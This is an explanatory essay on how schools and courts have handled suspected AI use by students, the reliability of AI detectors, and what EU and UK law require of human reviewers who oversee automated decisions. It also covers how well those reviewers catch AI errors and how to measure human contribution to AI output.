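In autumn 2023, a student, RNH, and a partner began a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar for an advanced history class. The teacher, Susan Petrie, says she told students they could use AI to brainstorm topics but not for their notes, script or final project. The students submitted their script through Turnitin, a service that checks work for copying and AI-generated text. Turnitin flagged parts of the script as AI-generated.

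Petrie then opened the document's revision history with a browser extension that shows how long students spent writing, how many edits they made and what they pasted. It showed large blocks of pasted text and that RNH had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours. Petrie ran two more tools, which she said also pointed to AI. She also couldn't verify the existence of at least three of the listed books. One footnote cited a book on Muslim pioneers by "Jane Doe".

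RNH then told the head of the department, Andrew Hoey, that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that can also generate text. He had pasted its output into the script, and he described his prompt.

Most of this evidence would have been weak by itself. RNH had a partner, so his 52 minutes did not have to account for the whole script, and students can paste in text they wrote elsewhere. The invented books suggest that AI supplied the references, but not that it wrote the sentences around them. Together, these facts left few innocent explanations, and RNH's admission removed most of the remaining doubt. The detector mainly prompted Petrie to look more closely. The family's lawyers questioned the accuracy of the detection tools, but the court did not have to decide that question because nobody disputed that RNH had used AI.

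Hoey gave RNH zero for the notes and the script and let him start again alone on a new topic. RNH got 65 out of 100 for the new project and a C-plus for the year. He also had to attend a Saturday detention, and the school's honor society rejected him at first but admitted him the following autumn.

### The defence that no rule banned AI

RNH's parents asked the court to clear his record and raise his grade to a B. They argued that the school's handbook did not mention AI, so the school had punished him for something it had "not expressly prohibited".

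Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson was not persuaded, because the handbook's examples of cheating included "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment" and nobody claimed that the school had authorised students to paste in AI text without attribution. RNH had also attended an English lesson on AI. The accompanying sheet prohibited using AI without explicit permission and required students to credit it even for ideas and to attach the entire exchange.

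RNH testified that he thought the lesson applied only to English. Some of the slides referred to the policies "for this class", which gives his claim some support. But Levenson thought a confused student would have asked. He also relied on a description of the lesson that RNH gave three months before the lawsuit, when RNH recalled the advice to "use your own intuition about right and wrong". American courts allow schools to punish misconduct even if no rule specifically forbids it.

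The parents also argued that copying from AI can't be plagiarism, because the handbook defined plagiarism as using the words of "another author" and an AI system is not an author. The US Copyright Office would agree that an AI system is not an author. Levenson replied that nobody knows exactly who composed the Bible, *Beowulf* or the works of Homer, yet students know they may not pass them off as their own. The reply seems right, because plagiarism misleads the teacher about the student whether or not it wrongs an author.

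Levenson had to decide only whether the officials could reasonably have thought RNH had cheated, not whether he had. The Supreme Court requires schools to tell students what they are accused of and hear their side before even a short suspension. The school had done both for RNH, whose punishment was lighter than that. To win on other grounds, his parents would have had to show that the school's conduct "shocks the conscience". On 20 November 2024, Levenson refused to order the school to change the grade or the record while the case went on. The family's lawyer said the case would continue (Meyer, 2024, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*).

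### Why directing and checking an essay is not enough

Petrie also worked out that, on quality alone, she would have given RNH 17 out of 20 for the notes and 24 out of 30 for the script. A film-maker who needed a script might have accepted this one once someone had fixed the footnotes. The school gave it no marks because, as Levenson put it, the project was meant to give students practice in research and writing and let the teacher assess those skills.

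RNH would have failed the verification test too, since he evidently never looked up the books. The own-work test can be much stricter. Suppose a more careful student chooses the thesis of an essay, writes forty prompts, rejects two drafts, checks every reference and can defend each paragraph. A lawyer who prepared a brief this way would have met the duty to check it, and a journal could accept a researcher who worked this way as an author if her contribution was substantial. But if the teacher set the essay to find out whether the student could write a clear argument, she has failed the own-work test, because the AI system wrote the essay.

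The accountability and verification tests let a person delegate a task and then take responsibility for the result, but the own-work test forbids delegating the task the teacher wants to assess, however well the student supervises it.

A student who doesn't declare their use of AI can be penalised even if they admit it later and put effort into the work. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA) reviews students' complaints about universities in England and Wales. Its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises the case of a student who told examiners that AI had helped to write a dissertation but had not declared this on the submission form. The university gave the dissertation a zero. The student complained of getting no credit for the admission or for their time and effort, but the OIA found the university's decision reasonable. The student was penalised for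 failing to acknowledge the AI, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had declared it.

How strict the test is depends on what the teacher is assessing. Architects already use image generators to develop ideas, and the University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* suggests that an architecture student might properly use one in a supervised exam, such as a mock meeting with a client. The student is then showing an ability to direct AI. The own-work test is also easier than the others in one respect, because a student who writes a muddled essay without help and checks none of it still passes the test, though the mark may be low.

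### One score of 100% and two of zero

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. Newby has autism, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with the essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, including Grammarly's. Both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

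The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. He advised Newby to reply that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

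On 28 January 2026, a New York trial court annulled Adelphi's finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, and everything else depended on that accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and made the appeal meaningless by giving it to the officer who had made the first decision. Adelphi argued that only its code of academic integrity applied, which would have excluded the right to an adviser, but Marber found that the rights in its general code of conduct covered plagiarism too.

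The judge, Marber, decided Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi on how the university had handled its accusation of AI plagiarism. She did not find that Newby had avoided using AI, and she did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was accurate. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* incorrectly reports that the court found he had not used AI.

The two cases ended differently partly because the legal standards differed. RNH's parents had to show that Hingham, a public school, had violated his constitutional rights, while Newby only had to show that Adelphi, a private university, had acted irrationally or broken its own rules. The evidence against Newby was also much weaker. In RNH's case, Petrie used the detector as a reason to look further and found pasted text and invented books, and RNH admitted what he had done. Apart from the detector score,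 Marber describes little evidence against Newby beyond Oelze's report that Newby had said he used Grammarly. Grammarly corrects spelling as well as generating text, so that remark could be an admission or mean almost nothing.

### What a detector score can prove

Newby's scores show that at least one detector was badly wrong about his essay, but not which one. His parents' results are weaker evidence than they look, because a family can try several detectors and submit only the favourable results. A university can likewise give too much weight to several detectors flagging the same essay. If three detectors look for similar features of style, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

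Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation* (2025) compares AI detectors with older plagiarism software. When the older software finds a match, the teacher can compare the essay with the source to see whether the student copied it. An AI detector produces a score, and even its makers can't say for certain why. Some detectors now give reasons for flagging particular passages, but a teacher still can't check how the detector reached its result.

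When few students cheat, a large share of even an accurate detector's accusations can be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 90 of those and 9 that students wrote themselves, so about one accusation in eleven is false. If AI wrote only 20, it flags 18 of those and about 10 that students wrote, so more than a third of the accusations are false. A given essay could get the same score in both cases.

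The result is worse for students whose writing the detector tends to mistake for AI. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest essays by people writing in a second language, and AI again wrote 20 of 1,000 essays, it flags 18 students who used AI and 49 who didn't. British universities usually decide these cases on the balance of probability, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. With these figures, a flag would meet that standard for the first group of students but fall well short for the second-language writers.

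Error rates depend on the detector, the AI model and how much the student edited the text, so a university can't assume that the rate from a published test applies to its own cases. Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, cite six studies to support their view that detectors are unreliable. They would use detectors only to give feedback or start a conversation with a student. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the Australian higher education regulator, TEQSA, calls it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty.

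Detectors can be useful even though they can't provide certainty, because a disciplinary panel doesn't need it. But they are unfair because some students can evade them more easily than others. The University of Sydney points out that some students have newer AI models, know how to disguise the output or can pay somebody to disguise it. Detectors are therefore most likely to catch the students with the least money or skill.

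### What counts as fair proof in England and Wales

OIA's *Casework note* tells universities that they must prove misconduct and students don't have to prove their innocence. It says universities should weigh a detector's result against other evidence and show it to the student in advance. They should also consider whether they are mistaking the effects of a disability or of writing in a second language for signs of AI.

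The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) published summaries of six student complaints on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). In one case, Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a viva, an oral examination about submitted work. The examiners decided that the student did not understand the coursework well enough to have written it. The student replied that a long time had passed since submission. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had relied on the viva alone. The examiners had asked about the subject but had given the student no chance to explain how they had worked on the assignment.

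In another case, an autistic student had given the university details of their planning and notes. The panel reasonably compared the essay with the student's earlier work, but it didn't share everything it had used for the comparison, so the student could not explain why the essays differed. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The panel had not relied on detection software alone, so a panel that reads an essay for itself can still reach a conclusion that is later dropped.

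Panels can also misreport what students tell them. One university claimed that a student had admitted in a viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had only described using Google to look for synonyms. The university had also ignored its own procedure for requesting notes and drafts. The OIA asked the university to reconsider the AI charge but accepted a separate finding that another person had helped the student too much.

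In a fifth case, the university took invented references as a strong sign that AI had written the essay. The student blamed poor record-keeping, identified the correct sources and supplied earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it rejected this evidence, and the university agreed to reconsider.

An invented reference in a journal article or court filing is itself a failure, because the author or lawyer should have checked it. A student's invented reference could justify a lower mark for the same reason. But if the university accuses the student of having AI write the essay, the reference is only a clue that AI wrote it.

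These rulings are mostly about procedure. The OIA doesn't decide whether a student used AI, and it gives no formula for combining a score, a viva and a set of drafts, so two panels could follow all its advice and still disagree about the same essay. It also sees only a small and unusual share of cases. It says it still receives few complaints about AI, perhaps because universities often respond to a first offence with advice or a light penalty, which gives students less reason to complain. Its data can't show how many students cheat undetected.

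### Records of the writing

Drafts and version histories can help students as well as teachers. A student who wrote an essay over two weeks in an online document usually has a record of sentences being added, moved and deleted. That record is better evidence than a detector score because it relates to how the student produced that particular essay. Chinese courts similarly prefer original records of prompts to a claimant's later account.

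A record of the writing process doesn't always help a student. A family in Palo Alto, California, sued over a November 2025 essay on *The Crucible* that a checker had flagged as 76% AI. According to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD's claims their son cheated*, the father said he had supplied drafts, revision history, timestamps and notes, but the school did not withdraw the accusation. The teacher made the student rewrite the essay and lowered his score to 65 out of 100. The family later dropped the suit, so no court examined the records.

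A version history shows only what happened inside one document. If a student drafts an honest essay on paper or in another program and pastes in the result, its history will look like that of the Hingham script. Hingham's English department had anticipated this and told students to write everything in a document that the school could replay and not to paste in blocks of text from elsewhere. Such a rule makes a large paste more suspicious, but it also means that the school watches how students write.

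The rule doesn't stop students from faking the record. A student can retype a chatbot's essay from a second screen over several evenings, adding a few spelling mistakes and corrections, or have a program type it. The history would show hours of work and no large pastes. A record of each keystroke might reveal that the student typed steadily from start to finish and rarely went back to change an argument. But some honest writers also type this way because they plan on paper first, and a student who knows what the software checks can go back and move a paragraph.

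A genuine keystroke record shows who typed an essay, but not whether the thesis and examples came from a chatbot. It is therefore better evidence that a student didn't paste the essay than that the ideas were the student's own. This limitation matters most when the teacher is assessing the student's thinking rather than the prose.

### Grading permission or supervising the student

Some institutions have tried to avoid disputes by telling students more precisely what they may do. The best-known scheme is the AI Assessment Scale, which *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports is available in over thirty languages. Perkins and colleagues set out the five levels of the original version:

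| Level | What students could do with AI | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No AI at any point |
| 2 | Brainstorm, structure and improve ideas | No AI content in the final work |
| 3 | Edit their own writing | Attach the original, without AI content |
| 4 | Complete specified parts and evaluate them | Cite the AI content |
| 5 | Use it throughout | No need to identify AI content |

The 2024 revision of the AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) keeps five levels but changes what they cover. According to Canterbury Christ Church University's *The AIAS 2024*, students at level 3 may now have AI draft text if they critically evaluate and modify it, and students at level 4 may use AI to complete any part of the task. Perkins and colleagues also dropped the original traffic-light colours, partly because red and green implied that some levels were better than others.

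A level on the AI Assessment Scale describes the AI use a teacher permits, so it can't show how a student actually used AI. At the revised level 3, one student might ask AI for a single counterargument while another has it draft every paragraph and changes a few words. *Structuring Transparency* therefore proposes separate forms on which students declare how they used AI within the permitted limits. In *How I use the AI Assessment Scale*, Furze (2025), one of the scale's creators, also rejects using it to set quotas, such as requiring that AI produce 20% of the work.

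Furze admits that the scale can't stop cheating. A teacher who lets students plan with AI at home can't make sure they stop there, so permitting any AI use at home in effect permits all of it. Perkins and colleagues say that earlier research found the scale reduced misconduct, partly by reframing how students use AI. That reduction may not mean students changed what they did, because recorded misconduct will fall whenever a school permits what it used to punish.

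The University of Sydney divides assessments into two "lanes". Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether to ban, restrict or allow AI. Open assessments include essays written at home, and *The Sydney Assessment Framework* says teachers cannot ban or restrict AI in them. The university argues that unenforceable rules make marks less meaningful, because the marks then partly measure who obeyed. Students who let AI do all their open work are expected to fail the secure assessments later.

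Perkins and colleagues reply that their scale is instead meant to help teachers and students discuss appropriate use. Many students probably want to know which uses will help them learn, and they can find out from a scale. But a university that certifies a graduate's ability to an employer needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether the graduate followed that advice.

The Hingham case slightly complicates Sydney's claim, because the school enforced a rule that closely resembles level 2. Petrie had told students they could brainstorm with AI but not write with it. The school could enforce this because RNH pasted the text, left in the invented books and then admitted what he had done. A student who retyped the script and checked the footnotes would probably have received a B-minus.

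TEQSA's guide lets universities choose how much to supervise. Lodge and colleagues describe one approach in which every subject has at least one secure task that students must pass, whatever their other marks. Universities can introduce this quickly, but it depends on dozens of teachers each running a secure task well. Another approach places fewer secure assessments at important points across the degree. This takes far more coordination and suits a medical degree better than one in which students choose most of their subjects. The guide is not binding, but Lodge writes in *From Compass to Map* that TEQSA would begin to regulate AI's risks to academic integrity in 2026.

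Supervision also limits what a university can assess. A three-hour exam can show whether a student understands a method, but not whether they could carry out a six-month research project. For this reason, Lodge and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on exams.

### Asking the student to explain

An oral examination lets a university assess long projects while testing the student in person. An examiner can ask why the student chose a method, what would change if an assumption were false, or what a sentence on page 12 means. A student who submitted an essay without reading it will usually struggle to answer these questions.

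The staff time needed to question students about their work depends on how often a university does it. Sydney received over 2.2 million assessment submissions in 2024. A 15-minute conversation about one in ten of them would take about 55,000 staff hours, roughly the annual working time of 34 full-time employees at 1,600 hours each. That is a lot of time, though perhaps not impossible for a university that already runs around 1,900 exams a year with more than 220,000 sittings. The estimate leaves out training, scheduling and record-keeping, and a second examiner would double the hours.

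Universities would have good reason to pay for the second examiner. Oral examiners usually ask each student different questions, so some students may get an easier exam than others. A nervous student may answer badly about work they did alone, and a student with a communication difference may need another format. The OIA cases also involved fading memory and panels that misremembered the answers, and a recording would fix only the last of these problems.

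Holding an oral exam by video would be cheaper but less secure. Staff at the University of Sydney's *Town Hall April 2025* (2025) heard about AI systems that can transcribe an online oral exam and help the student answer. Sydney now requires secure assessments to take place in person, where supervisors can restrict devices such as smart glasses and earpieces.

An oral exam is better at testing what a student knows than at finding out who wrote the essay. A student who had AI write it and then studied it for a week might answer every question, while someone who wrote their own essay long ago might not. Either result could mislead a misconduct panel. Sydney avoids this problem by splitting some assignments in two. Students can prepare a presentation with as much AI help as they like, then answer questions about it under supervision. The examiner doesn't have to work out who made the slides,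 because students have to show their knowledge in their answers.

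## What the law means by human oversight, and whether reviewers catch errors

Laws on human oversight concern a person who has to notice when an AI system is wrong and then correct, overrule or stop it. An organisation could test this ability about as directly as a university can test a student's knowledge by questioning the student in person. But the main European and British rules focus on whether the person has the information, training and authority to step in, and set no figure for how many errors the person should catch.

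### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight article covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

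Suppose a recruiter oversees a system that scores job applicants. Under Article 14, she must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to spot malfunctions. She might need to know that it handles career breaks badly. She must be able to interpret its output, so she should know whether a score of 72 is a probability or a rank. She must also be able to ignore or reverse a score, or decide not to use the system for a particular applicant. She also needs a stop button or similar control that brings the system to a safe halt.

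The remaining requirement concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. The developer has to enable the recruiter to "remain aware" of this tendency, which is less than enabling her to resist it. An inspector could test the stop button and ask the recruiter what a score means. Resistance to automation bias is harder to check, because a recruiter who can define the bias might still accept a wrong score.

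Most of Article 14 is about what the overseer could do. Peter LoDuca could have changed every word of the brief he signed in *Mata v. Avianca*, but he didn't read the cases it cited. Article 14 requires an actual check only before an organisation acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must verify the match separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

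The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start for most of these uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. A technical standard could eventually specify what effective oversight involves, but it was still under development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

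### When a person's involvement counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers many of the same decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, organisations may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, the law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. The restriction does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved. Organisations therefore have a reason to put an employee at the end of an automated process, whether or not the employee does anything useful.

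*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes European guidelines saying that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The draft gives examples of what a real reviewer can add. An algorithm might flag a huge payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma, which a person would recognise as a typo. Another might mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's score can't help much in the second case, because spotting the mistake takes information that the algorithm didn't have. *Better decision-making with AI* (July 2025) announced the authority's final guidance and repeated that human intervention must not be merely symbolic.

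The UK has replaced its version of Article 22, and since 5 February 2026 its law has been more permissive towards fully automated decisions, provided organisations have safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new law counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now be less tempted to use token reviewers, because they have less to gain by pretending that a person decided.

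The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists five factors for judging human involvement in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take the relevant data into account. These factors apply to every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens before any decision about a particular person. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did.

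In an ICO example that meets its standard, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example omits how long the manager spent and whether they had ever decided against a warning. It could describe a manager who asked the employee about each late arrival or one who glanced at a list.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance may still change, since the ICO called it "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

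### The Uber drivers' case

Drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether humans had really been involved in the decision. The drivers had lost significant income, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber told them the decision was final. They argued that software had made it without meaningful human intervention, in breach of Article 22. Uber replied that people had reviewed their cases.

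On 4 April 2023 the court ruled for the drivers. It rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023), partly because there had been no personal contact with the drivers (WageIndicator, *April 2023*).

The lack of contact with drivers is fairly strong evidence that the review was inadequate. If a suspicious pattern of trips has an innocent explanation, the driver is probably the person who knows it, and a reviewer who never asks has much the same data as the software. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a careful reviewer might find the explanation in the trip records. But a company that relies on such a review should be able to show what the reviewer examined and what could have changed their mind. The court concluded that the human review was inadequate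 without having to find that the drivers were innocent or that the software was often wrong.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed some permanently over persistently low ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which helped with the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

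Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The 2023 ruling suggests that Uber will have to show both that these reviews took place and that they could have changed the result.

### Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

People who rely on an automated aid make two kinds of mistake, known as errors of commission and errors of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, uses these established terms. An error of commission is following bad advice, such as rejecting a good applicant because the system scored her low. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system didn't flag. A reviewer who looks only at flagged cases can avoid errors of commission and still make many errors of omission.

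The usual difficulty in catching errors is that the AI is right most of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging answers with help from an AI system they know is usually but not always correct. Most reviewers are in the same position, because they see many correct recommendations and have to stay alert for the next wrong one. In the first study, people talked freely with the system, some after an intervention and others without one. The paper concludes that it is difficult to give such judges meaningful help.

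The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI. A reviewer deciding whether someone loses their income may try harder than someone labelling data, because more is at stake, but may also have hundreds of cases to get through. According to the report, the size of this bias towards accepting AI suggestions varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an organisation can't assume that the error rate from another experiment applies to its own reviewers.

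Expertise doesn't reliably stop reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, even though they had the knowledge to do better. It also cites a 1999 experiment on flying in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked their instruments less. The dermatology result means that a reviewer's qualifications, which the ICO counts as a factor, are weak evidence that the reviewer will catch a particular error, though it doesn't mean that a layperson would do as well as a doctor.

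*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Suppose a system reads a 200-page benefits file and reports that the claimant missed a deadline. If it gives the page number, the reviewer can check in a minute. If it instead gives a fluent explanation of why deadlines matter, that doesn't help the reviewer check the claim and may make an error more convincing.

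Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then does the whole job, which removes much of the reason for having the system. As a compromise, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that reviewers decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's answer, and that the organisation then compares the two.

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. The labelling experiment varied effort, not time, though someone with a daily quota has to save effort on some of the work. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research on social media moderators who typically had a few seconds per post. The researcher thought their work mainly gave an appearance of human agency. The authority declines to set a minimum time because cases differ so much.

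Reviewers may also notice an error and leave it uncorrected. The Dutch draft describes a Polish employment service whose handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer had warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff had the authority to overrule the algorithm but rarely did, so a regulator who read only the job description would have thought the oversight adequate.

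### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, an agency can adopt a bad algorithm and cite the required human reviewer as the safeguard. When the algorithm harms someone, the reviewer may take the blame for a choice that managers or developers made. Green and the researcher Ben Wagner discussed this problem at a 2024 event, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which compares human intervention in such cases to a band-aid on a broken process.

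An insurer might buy software that wrongly rejects 10% of valid claims. If the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of those mistakes, it still turns down 4% of valid claims, and it can tell each of those customers that a person looked at their claim. Customers or regulators might have forced the insurer to fix the software if it had no reviewers.

The best reply is that a reviewer doesn't have to be the only safeguard. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to handle the risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. Sacking the insurer's reviewers would not improve the software and would raise the share of wrongly rejected claims from 4% back to 10%. Having reviewers also gives an institution less legal protection than Green's argument suggests if courts examine what the reviewers actually did, as the Amsterdam court did.

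That reply depends on somebody investigating. The Uber drivers had to go to an appeal court, which few rejected claimants will do. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the Act for relying on oversight without any evidence that it works. That criticism is too sweeping, because some reviewers plainly do catch errors. But Article 14 does not itself require an organisation to find out whether its own reviewers do, and Green's objection is strongest against a rule that can be met just by having a person present.

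### Why approval rates mislead

The rate at which reviewers approve the AI's recommendations is the easiest figure for an organisation to collect. A very high rate may mean that reviewers aren't checking properly, or only that the system is good.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. One reviewer finds and rejects exactly those 20. Another rejects 20 at random without reading any, and on average catches fewer than one of the wrong ones. Both approve 98% of the recommendations. A third reviewer distrusts computers and rejects 300. At least 280 of those rejections are mistakes, even though the 70% approval rate makes this reviewer look more independent.

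A target would make the figure even less useful, because reviewers could meet it by choosing arbitrary cases to reject. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation. The ICO took a similar view in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO said that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

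### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test a reviewer by putting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping, and *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists it as an option. The organisation has to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone.

If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%. With only 50 errors, luck could have moved that figure quite a lot. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

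p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the detection rate and n the number of planted errors. Here the square root is about 0.069, so the margin is about 0.136 and the interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. The reviewer might miss more than half of such errors or only about a quarter. To narrow the margin to five percentage points, the organisation would need around 370 planted errors. The formula also assumes that each error is a separate test. If all 50 are misplaced commas, the result says a lot about commas and the interval is too narrow for errors in general.

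The test must include correct cases too, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 50 errors. Suppose a reviewer who catches 60% of errors also wrongly rejects 10% of correct recommendations. Among 1,000 real recommendations with 20 errors, they would catch about 12 errors and reject about 98 correct recommendations, so only about one rejection in nine would be justified. That may be acceptable if a rejection only leads to a second look, which takes a little time, but it is much worse if a rejection denies somebody a loan.

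A second reviewer with the same 60% detection rate would raise the combined rate to 84% if the two missed errors independently, because both would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In practice they would probably miss many of the same errors. A persuasive wrong explanation can mislead both, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

Unlike an approval rate, a detection rate measures whether a reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones. But it covers only planted errors, and the dangerous errors may be ones nobody expected. Reviewers may also behave differently during a test. They have more reason to stay alert if one case in ten contains a planted error than if the real error rate is one in 500. Some will learn to recognise the planted errors. Others may become more cautious about challenging the algorithm because they know someone is watching, a risk that Autoriteit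 Persoonsgegevens raises about monitoring in general.

To plant an error, the tester also has to know the right answer. That is easy when the error is a wrong date of birth and much harder when it is a judgement about whether an applicant would make a good manager. And a high score doesn't show that an organisation should be using the system at all. If a benefits agency applies an unfair rule, a reviewer who catches every departure from the rule will help the agency apply it more consistently.

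## Measuring how much a person directed an AI system

Planted errors can test how well a person judges an AI system's output, but not how much that person shaped it. To measure human direction, an assessor could calculate the person's share of the words, the information, the variation between possible outputs, or the decisions. All four measures apply to the invented case from the start, in which a person gives an agent a 60-word goal, picks one of its three plans and changes 180 words of the 6,000-word research report it delivers.

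### Share of words

The simplest measure is the share of words in the final text that the person wrote. The assessor needs only the agent's draft and the signed version, which a program can compare in seconds. Here the person wrote 180 of the 6,000 words, or 3%.

Two assessors who use the same program will get the same figure, but a different program may give a different one. Some programs treat a moved paragraph as a deletion plus new text, so if the person also moved a 300-word paragraph, the share could rise from 3% to 8%. A person who cut a quarter of the draft and added nothing would score zero.

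The main failure is that every word counts equally. Adding "not" to the main finding reverses the conclusion but counts as only one word. The goal isn't counted at all, and adding its 60 words to both the numerator and denominator would raise the share to only 4%.

### Share of information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure that takes the person's instructions into account. They use "information" in the technical sense of how improbable a text is under a language model. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries 10. The information in a text is the total number of bits across its tokens, calculated from the probability the model gave each one.

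The assessor calculates this sum twice, once without the person's input and once with it. If *x* is the input and *y* the output, the person's share is

φ = I(*x*; *y*) / I(*y*) = [I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)] / I(*y*),

where I(*y*) is the information in the output alone and I(*y* | *x*) is what remains once the model has seen the input. The difference, I(*x*; *y*), is the mutual information. Textbooks usually define mutual information as an average over all possible inputs and outputs, but Xie and colleagues calculate it for a single pair.

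Suppose the research report carries 9,000 bits on its own and 7,200 once the model is given the goal and the chosen plan. The goal and plan then account for 1,800 bits, or 20% of the report. But the agent wrote the plan, and the person only picked it from three equally likely options. That choice carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If each of the goal's 60 words carries about 6 bits, the goal carries about 360. An input can't account for more bits than it carries, so the person's share is at most about 4%.

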